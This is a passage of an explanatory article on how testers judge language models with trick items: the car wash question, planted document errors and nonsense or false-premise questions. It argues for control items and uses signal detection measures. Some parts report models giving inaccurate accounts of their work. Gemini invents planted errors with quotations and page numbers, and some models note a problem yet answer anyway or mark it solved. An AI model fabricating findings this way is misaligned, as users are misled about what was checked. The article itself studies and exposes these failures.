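| | Hit rate (pA) | False alarm rate (pR) | Selectivity (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
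| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

All ten models applied constraints that were absent more often than they missed real ones, so a test without control items would have overstated each model's score by 4 to 11 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, which puts it first on ordinary accuracy, but its false alarms drop it to fourth on paired accuracy. The order at the top is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals for selectivity overlap between the leader, DeepSeek V4 Pro (0.82 to 0.92), and Claude Opus 4.6 (0.74 to 0.89). GPT-5.4 (0.52 to 0.70) is clearly behind both.

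Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was as selective as the human raters, but the comparison favours the raters because their own judgements determined which scenarios were kept and which answers counted as correct.

A user may not mind false alarms much. Someone who needlessly drives 50 metres to buy a gift card still gets the card, but someone who walks to the car wash comes home with a dirty car. It might be reasonable to penalise missed constraints more heavily when choosing an assistant. Selectivity weights the two errors equally because it measures how far the decision depends on the constraint, which is what people wanted to know when they asked whether a model had understood the question.

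### Fixes and graders

Control items can also show that an apparent fix does nothing. Li and colleagues tried three instructions on four models. One instruction told the model to list the conditions for reaching the goal before it answered. Only one of the 12 combinations of instruction and model reliably improved selectivity, by 0.04. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable, hardly changed DeepSeek R1's hit rate but raised its false alarm rate by 0.31, which would have gone unnoticed without control items.

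Scoring control items can also go wrong. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers whose correctness they already knew. Given only the question, the correct answer and the model's response, the grader made no mistakes. When they also gave it the hidden constraint from the original version of each scenario, it still graded all 360 answers to the other versions correctly, but marked 95 of the 96 correct answers to control items wrong.

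In the sample, 24 of the 120 answers to control items were wrong, so the true false alarm rate was 20%. The informed grader would have reported 119 errors, or 99%, because it enforced the constraint even where the edit had removed it. A human tester who is pleased with a catch might make the same grading mistake and blame the model for it.

### Salience bias

Wu, Xue and colleagues argue in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (July 2026) that models fail the car wash test because of salience bias, in which numbers and other prominent details lead a model to start calculating and overlook a condition, even though it has the relevant knowledge. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, contains 1,145 requests that can't be carried out. In one, the user wants to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel, gives the distance, walking pace and price per trip, and asks how many trips it will take. To pass, a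 model must point out that the sand would run out of the funnel, and must not calculate the number of trips.

The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8% of the time, and eight models passed less than 30% of the time. These figures don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, because the team rewrote and selected the requests until models failed them. The team tested the requests on four of the 12 models during that selection.

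The main evidence that models have the relevant knowledge comes from asking them again. Wu and colleagues took cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem but answered the request anyway. When told that the request contained a trap, or asked only whether the impossible part was possible, each of the four got at least 90% of these cases right. The models had already mentioned the problem the first time, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. Depending on the model, another 29% to 60% of answers on the full benchmark never mentioned the problem. The experiment did not retest those, so it can't show whether the models had the relevant knowledge in those cases.

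SaliTrap also has no matched control items, meaning similar requests that can be carried out. Telling GLM-5.1 to check first whether the task is physically possible raised its pass rate from 25.9% to 57.4%. Wu and colleagues conclude that prompting largely corrects the bias, but the pass rate would also rise if the instruction just made the model quicker to object. Only control items would reveal whether that had happened.

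The experiments by Li and colleagues support part of this account. The need to bring the car made "walk" less likely even in the models that chose it, so it influenced their answers, but the distance influenced them more. On 19 HOB scenarios, each written with the misleading cue at three strengths, accuracy rose from 70.0% to 84.3% as the cue weakened. Stating the constraint outright helped most in the models that tended to miss it, such as Llama 4 Scout, while adding an irrelevant clause of the same length made almost no difference.

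Salience bias does not explain the false alarms, however. In a control item, the prominent detail points to the right answer, because walking is the best way to make a short trip to buy a gift card. A model that relied on such details would do very well on these items, but the ten models chose the wrong option 12% to 39% of the time.

### What the viral question revealed

The question did uncover a real weakness. Li and colleagues sort hidden constraints into five kinds, and the car wash question tests the one they call presence, where something has to be at the destination. The others cover means that can't do the job, preconditions that fail, services a place doesn't offer, and steps or opening hours that the plan misses. On the 16 presence scenarios in CORE-100, the ten models had a combined hit rate of 73%, against 92% to almost 100% for the other kinds. When the user wanted new tyres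 put on a car at a shop across the street, only 46% of the models' answers, on average, were "drive". Accuracy on HOB followed the same pattern, at 61.5% for presence and at least 81.7% for every other kind.

Most of these scenarios had never gone viral, so the weakness can't be limited to one famous sentence. Li and colleagues' results are more varied than their broader claim that frontier models "have not solved the car-wash problem" suggests. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every presence scenario right when the constraint applied.

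Like the "strawberry" question, the original car wash question is now too famous to show much about a new model. Danilevsky told IBM that it had already "been learned" because it was on Reddit. Even in February, an answer of "drive" could not show whether a model had noticed that the car needed to be at the car wash.

A wrong answer was also easy to overinterpret. Wunderlich asked how models that fail such a simple problem could handle "actual business logic", and recommended supplying models with more context, for which Opper sells tools. GPT-5.4's results in CORE-100 show why that inference is risky. The model caught only 47% of the presence constraints but every constraint of the other four kinds, so a tester's verdict on its common sense would have depended almost entirely on which kind of catch the tester tried.

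## Planted errors

Some testers plant an error in a report, contract or calculation to find out whether a chatbot "really reads" it. They treat catching the error as proof that the chatbot read and understood the text, and missing it as proof that the chatbot only skimmed, or that it never understands anything.

*On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can find the one inconsistency that financial experts put into each of 500 documents, such as company reports, economic analyses and non-fiction books. In one, a school district's enrolment table gives a total of 5,155 pupils, but the rows add up to 5,208. In another example, the text gives a sum of money as $32,813,163 and the table gives it as $38,813,163. A model has to add up five numbers to catch the first error, but can catch the second by comparing two.

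### What else can produce a catch

Catching a planted error is some evidence that a model read the passage, since it could hardly quote a mistake from text it never received. But a model can catch an error without understanding the document.

A model may catch a planted error because it stands out, not because the model has followed the argument. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted three errors in each of 150 academic papers: a misspelling, a reversed claim (such as "deteriorations" for "improvements") and an absurd phrase (such as "dolphin choir" in a paper about supply chains). When Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro checked between one and seven papers at a time, it found 9 of 12 absurd phrases but only 6 of 12 reversed claims. Twelve of each is too few to be sure of the difference, but it is what one would expect, because "dolphin choir" is an improbable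 phrase in any paper on logistics, and a program trained to predict words can detect that without understanding the paper's reasoning.

Some planted errors can be caught by mechanical comparison, without understanding the text. In *INVAR-Agri*, Oksanen (2026) planted errors in translated manuals for farm machinery, for example by changing a service interval from 30 hours to 300. A simple program caught every planted change to a number or unit by comparing the numbers and units in each translation with those in the English version.

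The tester's instructions can also help the model, as when "Find the mistake in this contract" reveals that there is one. Even without such a giveaway, detailed instructions can help some models find many more errors. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 177 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and compared a one-sentence request for a referee report with 978 lines of instructions on what to check. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9% of the errors with the short prompt and 37.3% with the long one. GPT-5.5 found about 61% with either.

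Finally, some models flag almost everything. Oksanen gave his task to a small language model, EuroLLM-1.7B, along with three worked examples, two of which contained errors. It flagged 99% of the passages he hadn't altered.

### Hits, false alarms and d-prime

Suppose models A and B both flag 90% of altered passages, but A flags 10% of clean passages and B flags 80%. A test with no clean passages would score both models at 90%.

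Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they report a difference. Applied to this test, the theory treats each passage as arousing some amount of suspicion. Altered passages arouse more on average, but the amount varies from passage to passage, following a bell curve of the same width for altered and clean passages. The model flags a passage whenever the suspicion exceeds a threshold. The distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread), is called d-prime:

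d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80%, 1.28 for 90% and −1.28 for 10%. The two models therefore score:

- Model A: 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56
- Model B: 1.28 − 0.84 = 0.44

A model that can't tell altered passages from clean ones has a d-prime of 0. Model B's d-prime is not far above that, and it catches as many errors as model A only because its threshold for flagging a passage is so low.

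Selectivity, the measure used for the car wash pairs, also separates the models, at 0.80 and 0.10. But selectivity changes when the threshold moves. If a user tells model A to flag only what it is sure about, and its false alarm rate drops to 1%, the theory predicts that its hit rate will drop to 59%. Its selectivity falls to 0.58, while its d-prime stays at 2.56. A model that catches 59% of planted errors can therefore be just as good at recognising them as one that catches 90%. (The calculation depends on the assumption about bell curves, and it needs an adjustment when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, which is common in small tests.)

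Some published results don't show whether a system is better at recognising errors or just has a lower threshold for commenting. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. But GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the papers and Reviewer3 made 125. Ranking all 11 systems by number of comments gives almost the same order as ranking them by catches, with only the top two swapping places. Litvak acknowledges that he didn't measure false positives, so the higher-scoring systems may recognise more errors or may just comment more.

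Zubeldia and colleagues did include clean copies of the papers. The best systems caught 71% of the planted errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning, and most of the 12 systems had false-positive rates below 10%. Strong models can evidently find many errors without flagging everything.

Oksanen measured both rates before and after training. His test set contained 5,332 planted errors in 24 languages, and he also sampled 2,016 unaltered passages. Without worked examples, the small model flagged 19% of each, so its d-prime was about zero. He then trained it on 17,295 examples from other manuals, and about half of the examples contained errors. Afterwards it flagged 91% of the planted errors and 3% of the unaltered passages, for a d-prime of about 3.2.

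This is a large improvement, but some of what the model learned was specific to the errors it was trained on. It caught at least 86% of the numbers that Oksanen had made ten times larger, but at most 55% of those he had made ten times smaller. It never caught the error when he changed "Nm", a unit of tightening torque, to "N". The manuals also all came from one manufacturer, and much of the test text appeared word for word in the training manuals.

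### When errors are rare

A tester who plants an error knows the document contains one, but someone using the model at work doesn't know whether theirs does, and most passages in a professional document are fine. The share of passages that contain an error, called the base rate, strongly affects how far the user can trust a flag. The table shows what happens if 5% of 1,000 passages contain an error.

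| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 50 altered passages | 45 | 45 |
| Flags on the 950 clean passages | 95 | 760 |
| Share of flags that are right | 32% | 5.6% |

Even for model A, which is good at recognising errors, about two thirds of flags are false alarms. With the stricter threshold, about 76% of its flags would be right, but it would miss about 20 of the 50 errors. That is an improvement if checking false alarms is a bigger problem for the user than missing errors.

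Oksanen's trained checker caught 91% of planted errors, but that rate doesn't measure how often it flags correct translations. When he ran it on 500 unaltered Finnish passages from a real manual, it flagged 20. He read all 20 and found that only one differed in meaning from the English. Half of the flags came from a normal Finnish way of expressing an obligation, which the checker mistook for a weakened "should".

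The same problem affects general-purpose models. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) examines contradictions in the documents that set out how an AI model should behave. One simple method was to ask a language model directly for inconsistencies between rules. This produced 221 reports, of which human checkers confirmed three (1.4%). Two other methods, which gave the model the whole document at once, produced 25 reports, none of which were confirmed. A common mistake was to notice that two rules seemed to conflict but miss a nearby exception that resolved the conflict.

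### Unplanted flags that turn out to be right

Real documents contain mistakes that nobody planted, so a model that flags a passage without a planted error may still be right. Lovering and colleagues had GPT-5 look for inconsistencies in 50 research papers to which they had added no errors. It made 196 suggestions. Scoring against a list of planted errors would have counted all of them as wrong, but two of the researchers judged that 136 were real inconsistencies that the papers' authors had missed.

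The inconsistencies don't mean that the papers were badly flawed, since none changed a paper's conclusions and some of the papers were unfinished drafts. Deciding what counted as an inconsistency was also difficult. The two judges initially agreed on only 68% of the suggestions and settled the rest by discussion.

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, made the opposite assumption and counted every flag that matched no listed error as false. They did so because their case studies with experts suggested that the models were very unlikely to have found real errors missing from the list. The list had 91 errors from 83 published papers, all acknowledged by the papers' authors and serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its flags matched one. The assumption may be right for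 errors this serious, but the work on GPT-5 makes it risky to assume that there were no smaller ones, so 6.1% is best read as the minimum share of o3's flags that were correct. The models also date from early 2025 and are much weaker than current ones.

A tester who can't have every flag checked can give the model altered and unaltered copies of the same passage and compare its responses. If the model raises the same objection to both, the planted error didn't cause it. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) uses matched items of this kind to test a program trained to find inconsistencies in radiology reports. The program flagged 97.7% of the inconsistent items and 0.6% of the consistent ones. It got all four items right in 94.4% of the matched groups of four, which a program that flagged everything could never do.

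Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. GPT-5 recovered 64% of the errors that the financial experts had planted. But when Lovering and colleagues tested models on 45 financial reports in which analysts had found mistakes, the best scores on their measures ranged from 7% to 11%. Most of these mistakes were in long tables, so the difference may depend more on the kind of error than on whether it was planted. GPT-5 found 12 of 25 inconsistencies that researchers had later corrected in their own papers.

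### Invented findings

Parekh and colleagues tested how well a model finds errors when it has more documents to check. They scored Gemini 3.0 Pro on 60 of their papers. It found 3 of the 6 planted errors when it had one paper at a time, 18 of 30 in batches of three and seven papers, and 4 of 144 in a set of 48 papers. With so few errors, the results for single papers and small batches are too close to tell apart, but the drop on the large set is too large to be chance.

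The model returned neat tables with page numbers, quotations and reasons, and did not report that it was unable to do the job. Many of the entries were for errors that didn't exist. The planted errors included phrases such as "dolphin choir", and the model invented others in the same style, such as "telepathic squirrel", "quantum-powered toaster" and "disco-dancing warehouse", which don't appear in any of the papers. In one case it reported "disco dance" where the planted phrase was "volcano dance", which a lenient judge might have counted as correct.

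Parekh and colleagues attribute the collapse to overload but acknowledge that the model may have failed to open many of the papers, all of which they supplied as web addresses. Batch size is a doubtful explanation because they split the 48 papers into batches of eight, only one more than the batch of seven in which the model had found 15 of 21 errors. They also used a free version of a single model, ran each condition once and included no clean papers. When the model reported six errors in one paper, none of them planted, they didn't check whether any were real.

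The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well a model reads a long document. It does show that a convincing list of findings does not prove that the model read anything. A user can detect this failure in seconds by searching the document for the model's supposed quotations.

### Noticing an error without reporting it

A model that fails to flag a planted error hasn't necessarily overlooked it. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, gave 12 models engineering problems, half of which were impossible because a beam carried more than its collapse load or a disk spun faster than its burst speed. The other half were controls that stayed within these limits. The models had to calculate several quantities and label each problem "solved" or "cannot solve". The table shows how often five of the models declined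 to solve a problem.

| | Impossible designs rejected (of 38) | Valid designs rejected (of 38) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 38 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 29 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 | 0 |

GPT-6-Luna rejected nearly half of the valid designs. Without these control items, it would look almost as good as Fable 5.1 and far better than Opus 5. Its selectivity is 0.29, close to Opus 5's 0.26, but its d-prime is only about half as high (0.8 against 1.6, with a standard adjustment for rates of zero). Opus 5 seems to have a very high threshold for declining to answer.

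Its replies support this explanation. In many of the cases where Opus 5 accepted an impossible beam, it wrote that the load exceeded the limit and then reported "solved" anyway. Yang and Wang suspected that the rule for declining was partly responsible. It told the model to decline if it could not "give a valid answer", but three of the four quantities they asked for did have valid answers. They tried three versions of the rule on the same 20 impossible beams:

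- With the original rule, Opus 5 rejected 3.
- When the rule told it to decline if any of the quantities had no valid value, it rejected 10.
- When it could give each quantity its own status, it rejected 14.

It didn't reject a valid beam under any of these rules. The rise from 3 to 10 is unlikely to be chance, though the further rise to 14 could be. The gains from giving each quantity its own status did not carry over consistently to new designs. Yang and Wang also asked a simpler question about the new designs, whether the beam or disk could reach the stated load or speed at all. Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs and none of the 40 valid ones when asked this question. It had accepted 21 of the same impossible designs when it had to give a full answer with a single status.

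The tester can also be at fault. Of the original 20 beam designs, 14 were impossible only under an unstated assumption about which of two sections determines the beam's strength at the middle support. When Yang and Wang stated the assumption and said that the figures were exact, Opus 5 rejected 5 of the 20, compared with none in a fresh run of the original wording. The ambiguity therefore explains at most some of the misses.

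Grades are an even less direct sign of what a model has noticed. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, took an AI-written project about earthquakes and made seven copies with one planted error each. Seven models graded these copies and an unchanged one three times each. The unchanged copy averaged 95%. The copy whose data were random numbers averaged 14%, because six graders gave it zero, as the marking rules required for made-up data, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave it 100%. The other six copies each averaged between 90% and 95%, including one that stated the wrong main finding.

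The graders may have noticed the errors despite these small deductions. The marking scheme spread 108 points over 26 criteria, so a grader could notice a wrong finding and take off only a few points. The same grader's marks also varied by almost four percentage points on average when it regraded the same work. The experiment shows that a high mark from a model doesn't guarantee that a project is correct, but we can't tell from the marks alone how many errors the graders recognised.

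### How many planted errors people find

A tester should know how many planted errors a competent person would find before concluding from a miss that a model can't read. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, tested 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ with three papers, each containing nine major and five minor planted methodological errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%. Houghton (2022), in *Keep calm and carry on*, reports that they found only about one of the five minor errors.

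Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned some of the reviewers to training, but the training made little difference. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, later reviewed ten studies and likewise concluded that training may make reviewers slightly better at detecting errors.

The reviewers may have noticed more than they reported. Houghton points out that some recommended rejecting a paper before they had found all its errors, which is sensible if one serious flaw is enough to reject it. Others may not have known much about randomised trials, the kind of study they were reviewing.

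These experts probably missed errors because errors in a long text are hard to find, not because they didn't read the papers, as testers who treat a miss as proof would have to conclude about most of them. People who understand a text still miss many of its errors. A model's miss is therefore weak evidence that it lacks understanding, though it is a good reason not to rely on the model alone to check a contract. Invented quotations are more damaging, because an honest reviewer who misses an error does not invent another and cite a page number for it.

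The same figures don't show that models read better than experts. GPT-5.5 caught 71 of Litvak's 100 errors, but the experts were tested on different errors in different papers. The model's score also depends on how hard Litvak made the test. Models caught the errors in his first version so easily that he replaced them with subtler ones, and he could presumably have kept making them subtler until the best score was 30%.

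Chance also affects the result when a tester tries a model only once. In the experiment by Son and colleagues, o3 found 18.4% of the errors in a single try and 37.8% in at least one of four tries, so it was able to find many of the errors it missed the first time. But if o3 had had an 18.4% chance of finding each error on every try, it would have found about 56% of them in four tries, so it must have missed some errors much more consistently than others.

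Such consistent misses are better evidence about a model than a single failure, especially if the missed errors have something in common. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) distinguishes surface errors, such as a wrong sign that a reader can spot within one equation, from faults of logic or experimental design that require the surrounding context. If a model caught only surface errors, the tester would have some reason to doubt that it had followed the argument. In Litvak's test, the seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For example, he had deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. To catch this, a reviewer has to know that such a paper should include the statement and notice that it is missing.

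## Nonsense questions and false premises

A tester can also plant the error in the question. Some questions rest on a false premise, such as one about the world record for walking across the English Channel. Others make no sense, such as one about the number of pieces of sound in a cloud. Testers expect a model that understands the question to object, and take a straight answer as proof that the model doesn't know what the words mean.

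### Three rounds with GPT-3

In June 2022 The Economist published *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, in which the cognitive scientist described nonsense questions that he and his colleague David Bender had put to GPT-3, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, GPT-3 answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. It also answered that a typical cumulonimbus cloud contains around 1,000 pieces of sound, and that the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time in October 2016. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless" and concluded that GPT-3 had no concepts behind its words and couldn't tell when it was babbling.

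The answers showed that GPT-3 would readily invent facts, but not why. A model that understood nothing about bridges would answer this way, but so might a model that did understand them and had learned from its training text that questions are normally followed by answers. Hofstadter and Bender published no sensible questions for comparison, and nothing in the published exchanges indicated to GPT-3 that it could object to a question.

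LessWrong forum user rictic replied with *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*. The post points out that a Sudanese refugee nearly walked across the English Channel through the tunnel in 2015, so one of the absurd questions had some basis in fact. More importantly, rictic told GPT-3 to answer "yo be real" if a question was nonsense and to answer normally if it was about something that had really happened. A coin flip decided whether each question would be nonsense or real. On the first and only attempt, GPT-3 reliably told the two apart.

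This was enough to defeat Hofstadter's inference from the straight answers, since GPT-3 could separate his kind of nonsense from ordinary questions when instructed to, but it did not show that GPT-3 understood the questions. One commenter on the post argued that the instruction had made the task far easier, and illustrated this with guessed figures. If GPT-3 initially gives a question a 1 in 10,000 chance of being nonsense, raising that to 80% takes evidence about 40,000 times as likely to appear in a nonsense question as in a sensible one. If the instruction raises the initial chance to 1 in 3, the evidence needs to be only 8 times as likely. An odd pairing of words, such as "Obama" and "prime number", might provide that much evidence even if GPT-3 understood neither term.

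The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense, so he asked it questions that were unusual but meaningful. He also allowed a third reply, "I don't know", because people might well say "yo be real" to a question nobody could be expected to answer. GPT-3 still replied "yo be real" when he asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, and whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. Davis also tried some of the questions with rictic's exact instruction, and GPT-3 again replied "yo be real" to the ones it had previously labeled nonsense.

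Davis showed that GPT-3 raised false alarms, but not how often. He asked only about 25 questions, and GPT-3 wrongly called three of them nonsense. Even if these questions were a random sample of unusual questions, the true false alarm rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 30%. Davis called the sample "very small", and thought that GPT-3 did better than chance but was "certainly not reliable". Few of his questions were actually nonsense (one, about the prophet Amos's pet lobster, was), so we can't learn much about the hit rate from his experiment.

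### The Moses illusion

People also answer questions that they have good reason to reject. Many say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated this "Moses illusion" in 1981. They warned participants that some questions might be distorted, much as rictic warned GPT-3. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* recounts that participants still gave the mistaken answer 52.3% of the time across four such questions, despite having the relevant knowledge. The rate fell to 26.5% when they had to judge a statement beginning "Moses took two animals" as true or false.

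Hofstadter's reasoning would imply that half of these participants did not know who built the Ark. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) uses the illusion to warn against denying that a model has a capacity because of isolated failures, but accepts that such failures provide some information about how a mind works.

Older models were prone to similar errors. One question in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) asks which famous artist designed the Sagrada Familia "located in Madrid", when the church is in Barcelona. A later version of GPT-3 fell for questions like this 72% of the time. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 52.3%, because the questions were different and a warning can affect a model's answers as much as a person's. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) did warn its models, telling ChatGPT and the smaller Vicuna to reply "wrong"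 if something was wrong with a question.

The Moses illusion only partly excuses GPT-3's answers, because it is strongest when the false detail is familiar and close to the true one, as when Moses replaces Noah. Few adults would give a date when asked when Egypt was carried across the Golden Gate Bridge, but GPT-3 did.

### BullshitBench

The best-known current test of this kind is BullshitBench, by Peter Gostev of Arena, a company that ranks chatbots by users' votes. The second version, from 2026, has 100 nonsense questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics. The questions use real terminology and 13 techniques, such as inventing a plausible framework or applying a real mechanism where it doesn't belong. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) grade every response as clear pushback, partial recognition or accepted nonsense, and their grades agree about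 80% of the time.

Arena published results for 88 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Rates of clear pushback ranged from 2% for models such as GPT-4o-mini to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each reached 48%. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, and in several model families it lowered the score.

In the 2026 talk *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, Gostev gave the example of asking how much of the variation in a team's release frequency comes from its indentation style and how much from the length of its variable names, after controlling for the code repository's age and average file size. Claude Sonnet replied that nobody could meaningfully measure this. Gemini conceded that the question didn't strictly make sense, but suggested that both could be proxies for a team's engineering culture. Gostev presents Gemini's answer as going along with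 nonsense. But a statistician could collect the figures for several hundred projects and run the analysis, so the question seems closer to Davis's hot dog stand than to Hofstadter's cloud. The result would show very little about causes, and Gemini's remark about proxies is roughly the explanation a statistician would give.

BullshitBench also lacks the sensible questions that rictic and Davis used. All 100 prompts are nonsense, according to the project's page, *BullshitBench v2*, which Gostev maintains under the name petergpt. We therefore can't tell from the published scores how much of Claude's lead comes from recognising nonsense and how much from a lower threshold for objecting.

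*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) shows why control questions are useful. It tests a small model that runs on users' devices. The model declined to answer 30.9% of 110 questions with false premises and confidently made up answers to the rest. It also declined 0.7% of 150 answerable control questions. The paper concludes that the model fails to recognise when it shouldn't answer, but these rates give a d-prime of about 2, well above the zero expected if the model treated both sets alike. The model evidently responds to something that distinguishes the two sets, and may just have a very high threshold for declining.

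### Noticing and objecting

Gostev's charts label the share of answers with clear pushback the "detection rate", but clear pushback requires more than detection. The model must also call out the nonsense clearly and avoid carrying on as if the question were valid. This makes a large difference for some models. In results added in May 2026, the chat version of GPT-5.5 clearly pushed back on 34 of 100 questions, raised a problem but still engaged with 39, and accepted the other 27. Its detection rate is 34% if only clear pushback counts and 73% if raising any problem counts.

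*BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique*, an independent reanalysis of 8,000 responses, found signs that models had noticed the nonsense even in some responses that failed outright. Phrases such as "not a real concept" appeared in 194 of 3,242 failures, or 6%. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash noted that "fiduciary intensity" is not a standard legal term and then defined it anyway. A broader search raised the figure to 25%, but the critique rightly gives this result little weight, because most of the extra matches were words such as "metaphor" that occurred more often in failures than in passes. Giving the 6% partial credit would raise no company's average by more than 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 2. The overlap between noticing nonsense and objecting to it therefore matters much more in the middle grade than among the failures.

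The critique also questions the judges' reliability. It measures their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, and gets 0.664 if the three grades are treated as unrelated categories and 0.796 if they are treated as a scale. The usual minimum is 0.667 for tentative conclusions and 0.8 for firm ones. The grades do form a scale, so the agreement is high enough for tentative conclusions, although the critique describes both figures as just short of that standard. Favoritism by the judges doesn't seem to explain Claude's lead. The Claude judge marked Anthropic's models slightly lower than the other two judges did, while the GPT judge marked OpenAI's models 0.26 points higher.

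Arena and the critique give different explanations for the disappointing effect of reasoning. Arena suggests that developers train reasoning models to solve whatever problem they receive. When Gostev read the steps GPT-5.4 wrote, he often found one line questioning the premise, followed by 20 paragraphs trying to solve the problem. The critique attributes the effect to the grading instructions, which ask whether the answer outweighs the pushback and so penalise long replies. Scores tended to fall when reasoning made replies longer, but the correlation was only −0.38, so length accounts for about 14% of the variation.

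One of the critique's examples supports the benchmark. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro dismissed a nonsensical legal question in its opening sentence. With reasoning, it called the same question "magnificent" and began answering it. According to the critique, the second reply shows deeper understanding, but a user would have come away believing the nonsense. The critique acknowledges that a model that notices that a medical concept is invented but still gives instructions based on it is no safer than one that never noticed.

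From a user's point of view, then, clear pushback makes sense to measure. To find out what a model has noticed, a tester can present the same falsehood in different ways. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that models object less often when a user relies on a false claim while asking for information than when the user asks them to check the claim. Models also objected less to claims attributed to a textbook than to the same kind of claim from a friend, which suggests that deference, as well as knowledge, affects the result. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) borrows the psychologists' term "semantic illusion" for wrong answers from a model that can answer an equivalent question correctly.

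*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looks inside a small model, Minerva-7B, for knowledge missing from its answers. The experiment paired 25 facts with matching falsehoods and introduced each falsehood in five ways. The model answered incorrectly in 29 of the 125 cases, and in 25 of these the researchers could read the true answer from its internal values. It got all 20 control questions right. It went wrong on 18 of the 25 facts when the question took the falsehood for granted, but on only 3 when the prompt used a framing labelled "false premise". These results make ignorance a poor explanation for most of the errors, though they don't prove that the model was using the true answer found inside it.

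A model can also refuse to answer a question without having identified anything wrong with it. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested models on questions with false premises in prompts of increasing length. Claude Haiku never refused to answer at 2,000 tokens but refused 89.6% of the time at 128,000, even though it almost never accepted the false premise at any length. A tester who counted every refusal as a detected false premise would conclude that the model got better at detecting them as the prompt grew.

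### Training a model to push back

Arena concludes that detecting nonsense is "a trainable capability" that doesn't simply emerge from size or reasoning. Its main evidence is the rise in Anthropic's scores, from 43% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Size alone doesn't explain the differences between companies, since DeepSeek V3.2 has 685 billion parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) but scored only 13%. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* lists false-premise questions among the company's honesty tests, so Anthropic was measuring this behaviour around the time its scores jumped. This evidence doesn't show what Anthropic changed in training, but it's plausible that the company deliberately tried to make its models more candid.

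Such training could make a model better at recognising nonsense, more willing to point out nonsense it already recognises, or more likely to find fault with any question that sounds odd. Any of these changes would raise its BullshitBench score. A model that had learned to find fault with odd-sounding questions would also object to Davis's unusual but meaningful ones. To separate recognition from willingness, a tester could ask the model whether each question makes sense, both before and after training. If it answered well before training, the later rise in pushback came mostly from willingness.

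An ability that has to be trained is still real, and people also learn to spot trick questions. Oksanen's training greatly raised his translation checker's d-prime, so the checker wasn't merely flagging more. But if Anthropic's models improved mainly by becoming more willing to object, the earlier 43% greatly understated how much nonsense Claude Opus 4.1 could recognise. In that case, anyone who took that score as a measure of the model's understanding would have made the same mistake as Hofstadter, using 100 questions.

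## Reframing an either-or question

A manager tells a chatbot about a support team that keeps missing its deadlines, and asks whether this is a people problem or a process problem. The chatbot replies that it is neither, and that the company lacks clear priorities. People who use such questions as a test count this as a pass because the model rejected both options and offered a third. If the model picks "process", they take that as a sign that it can't think beyond the question.

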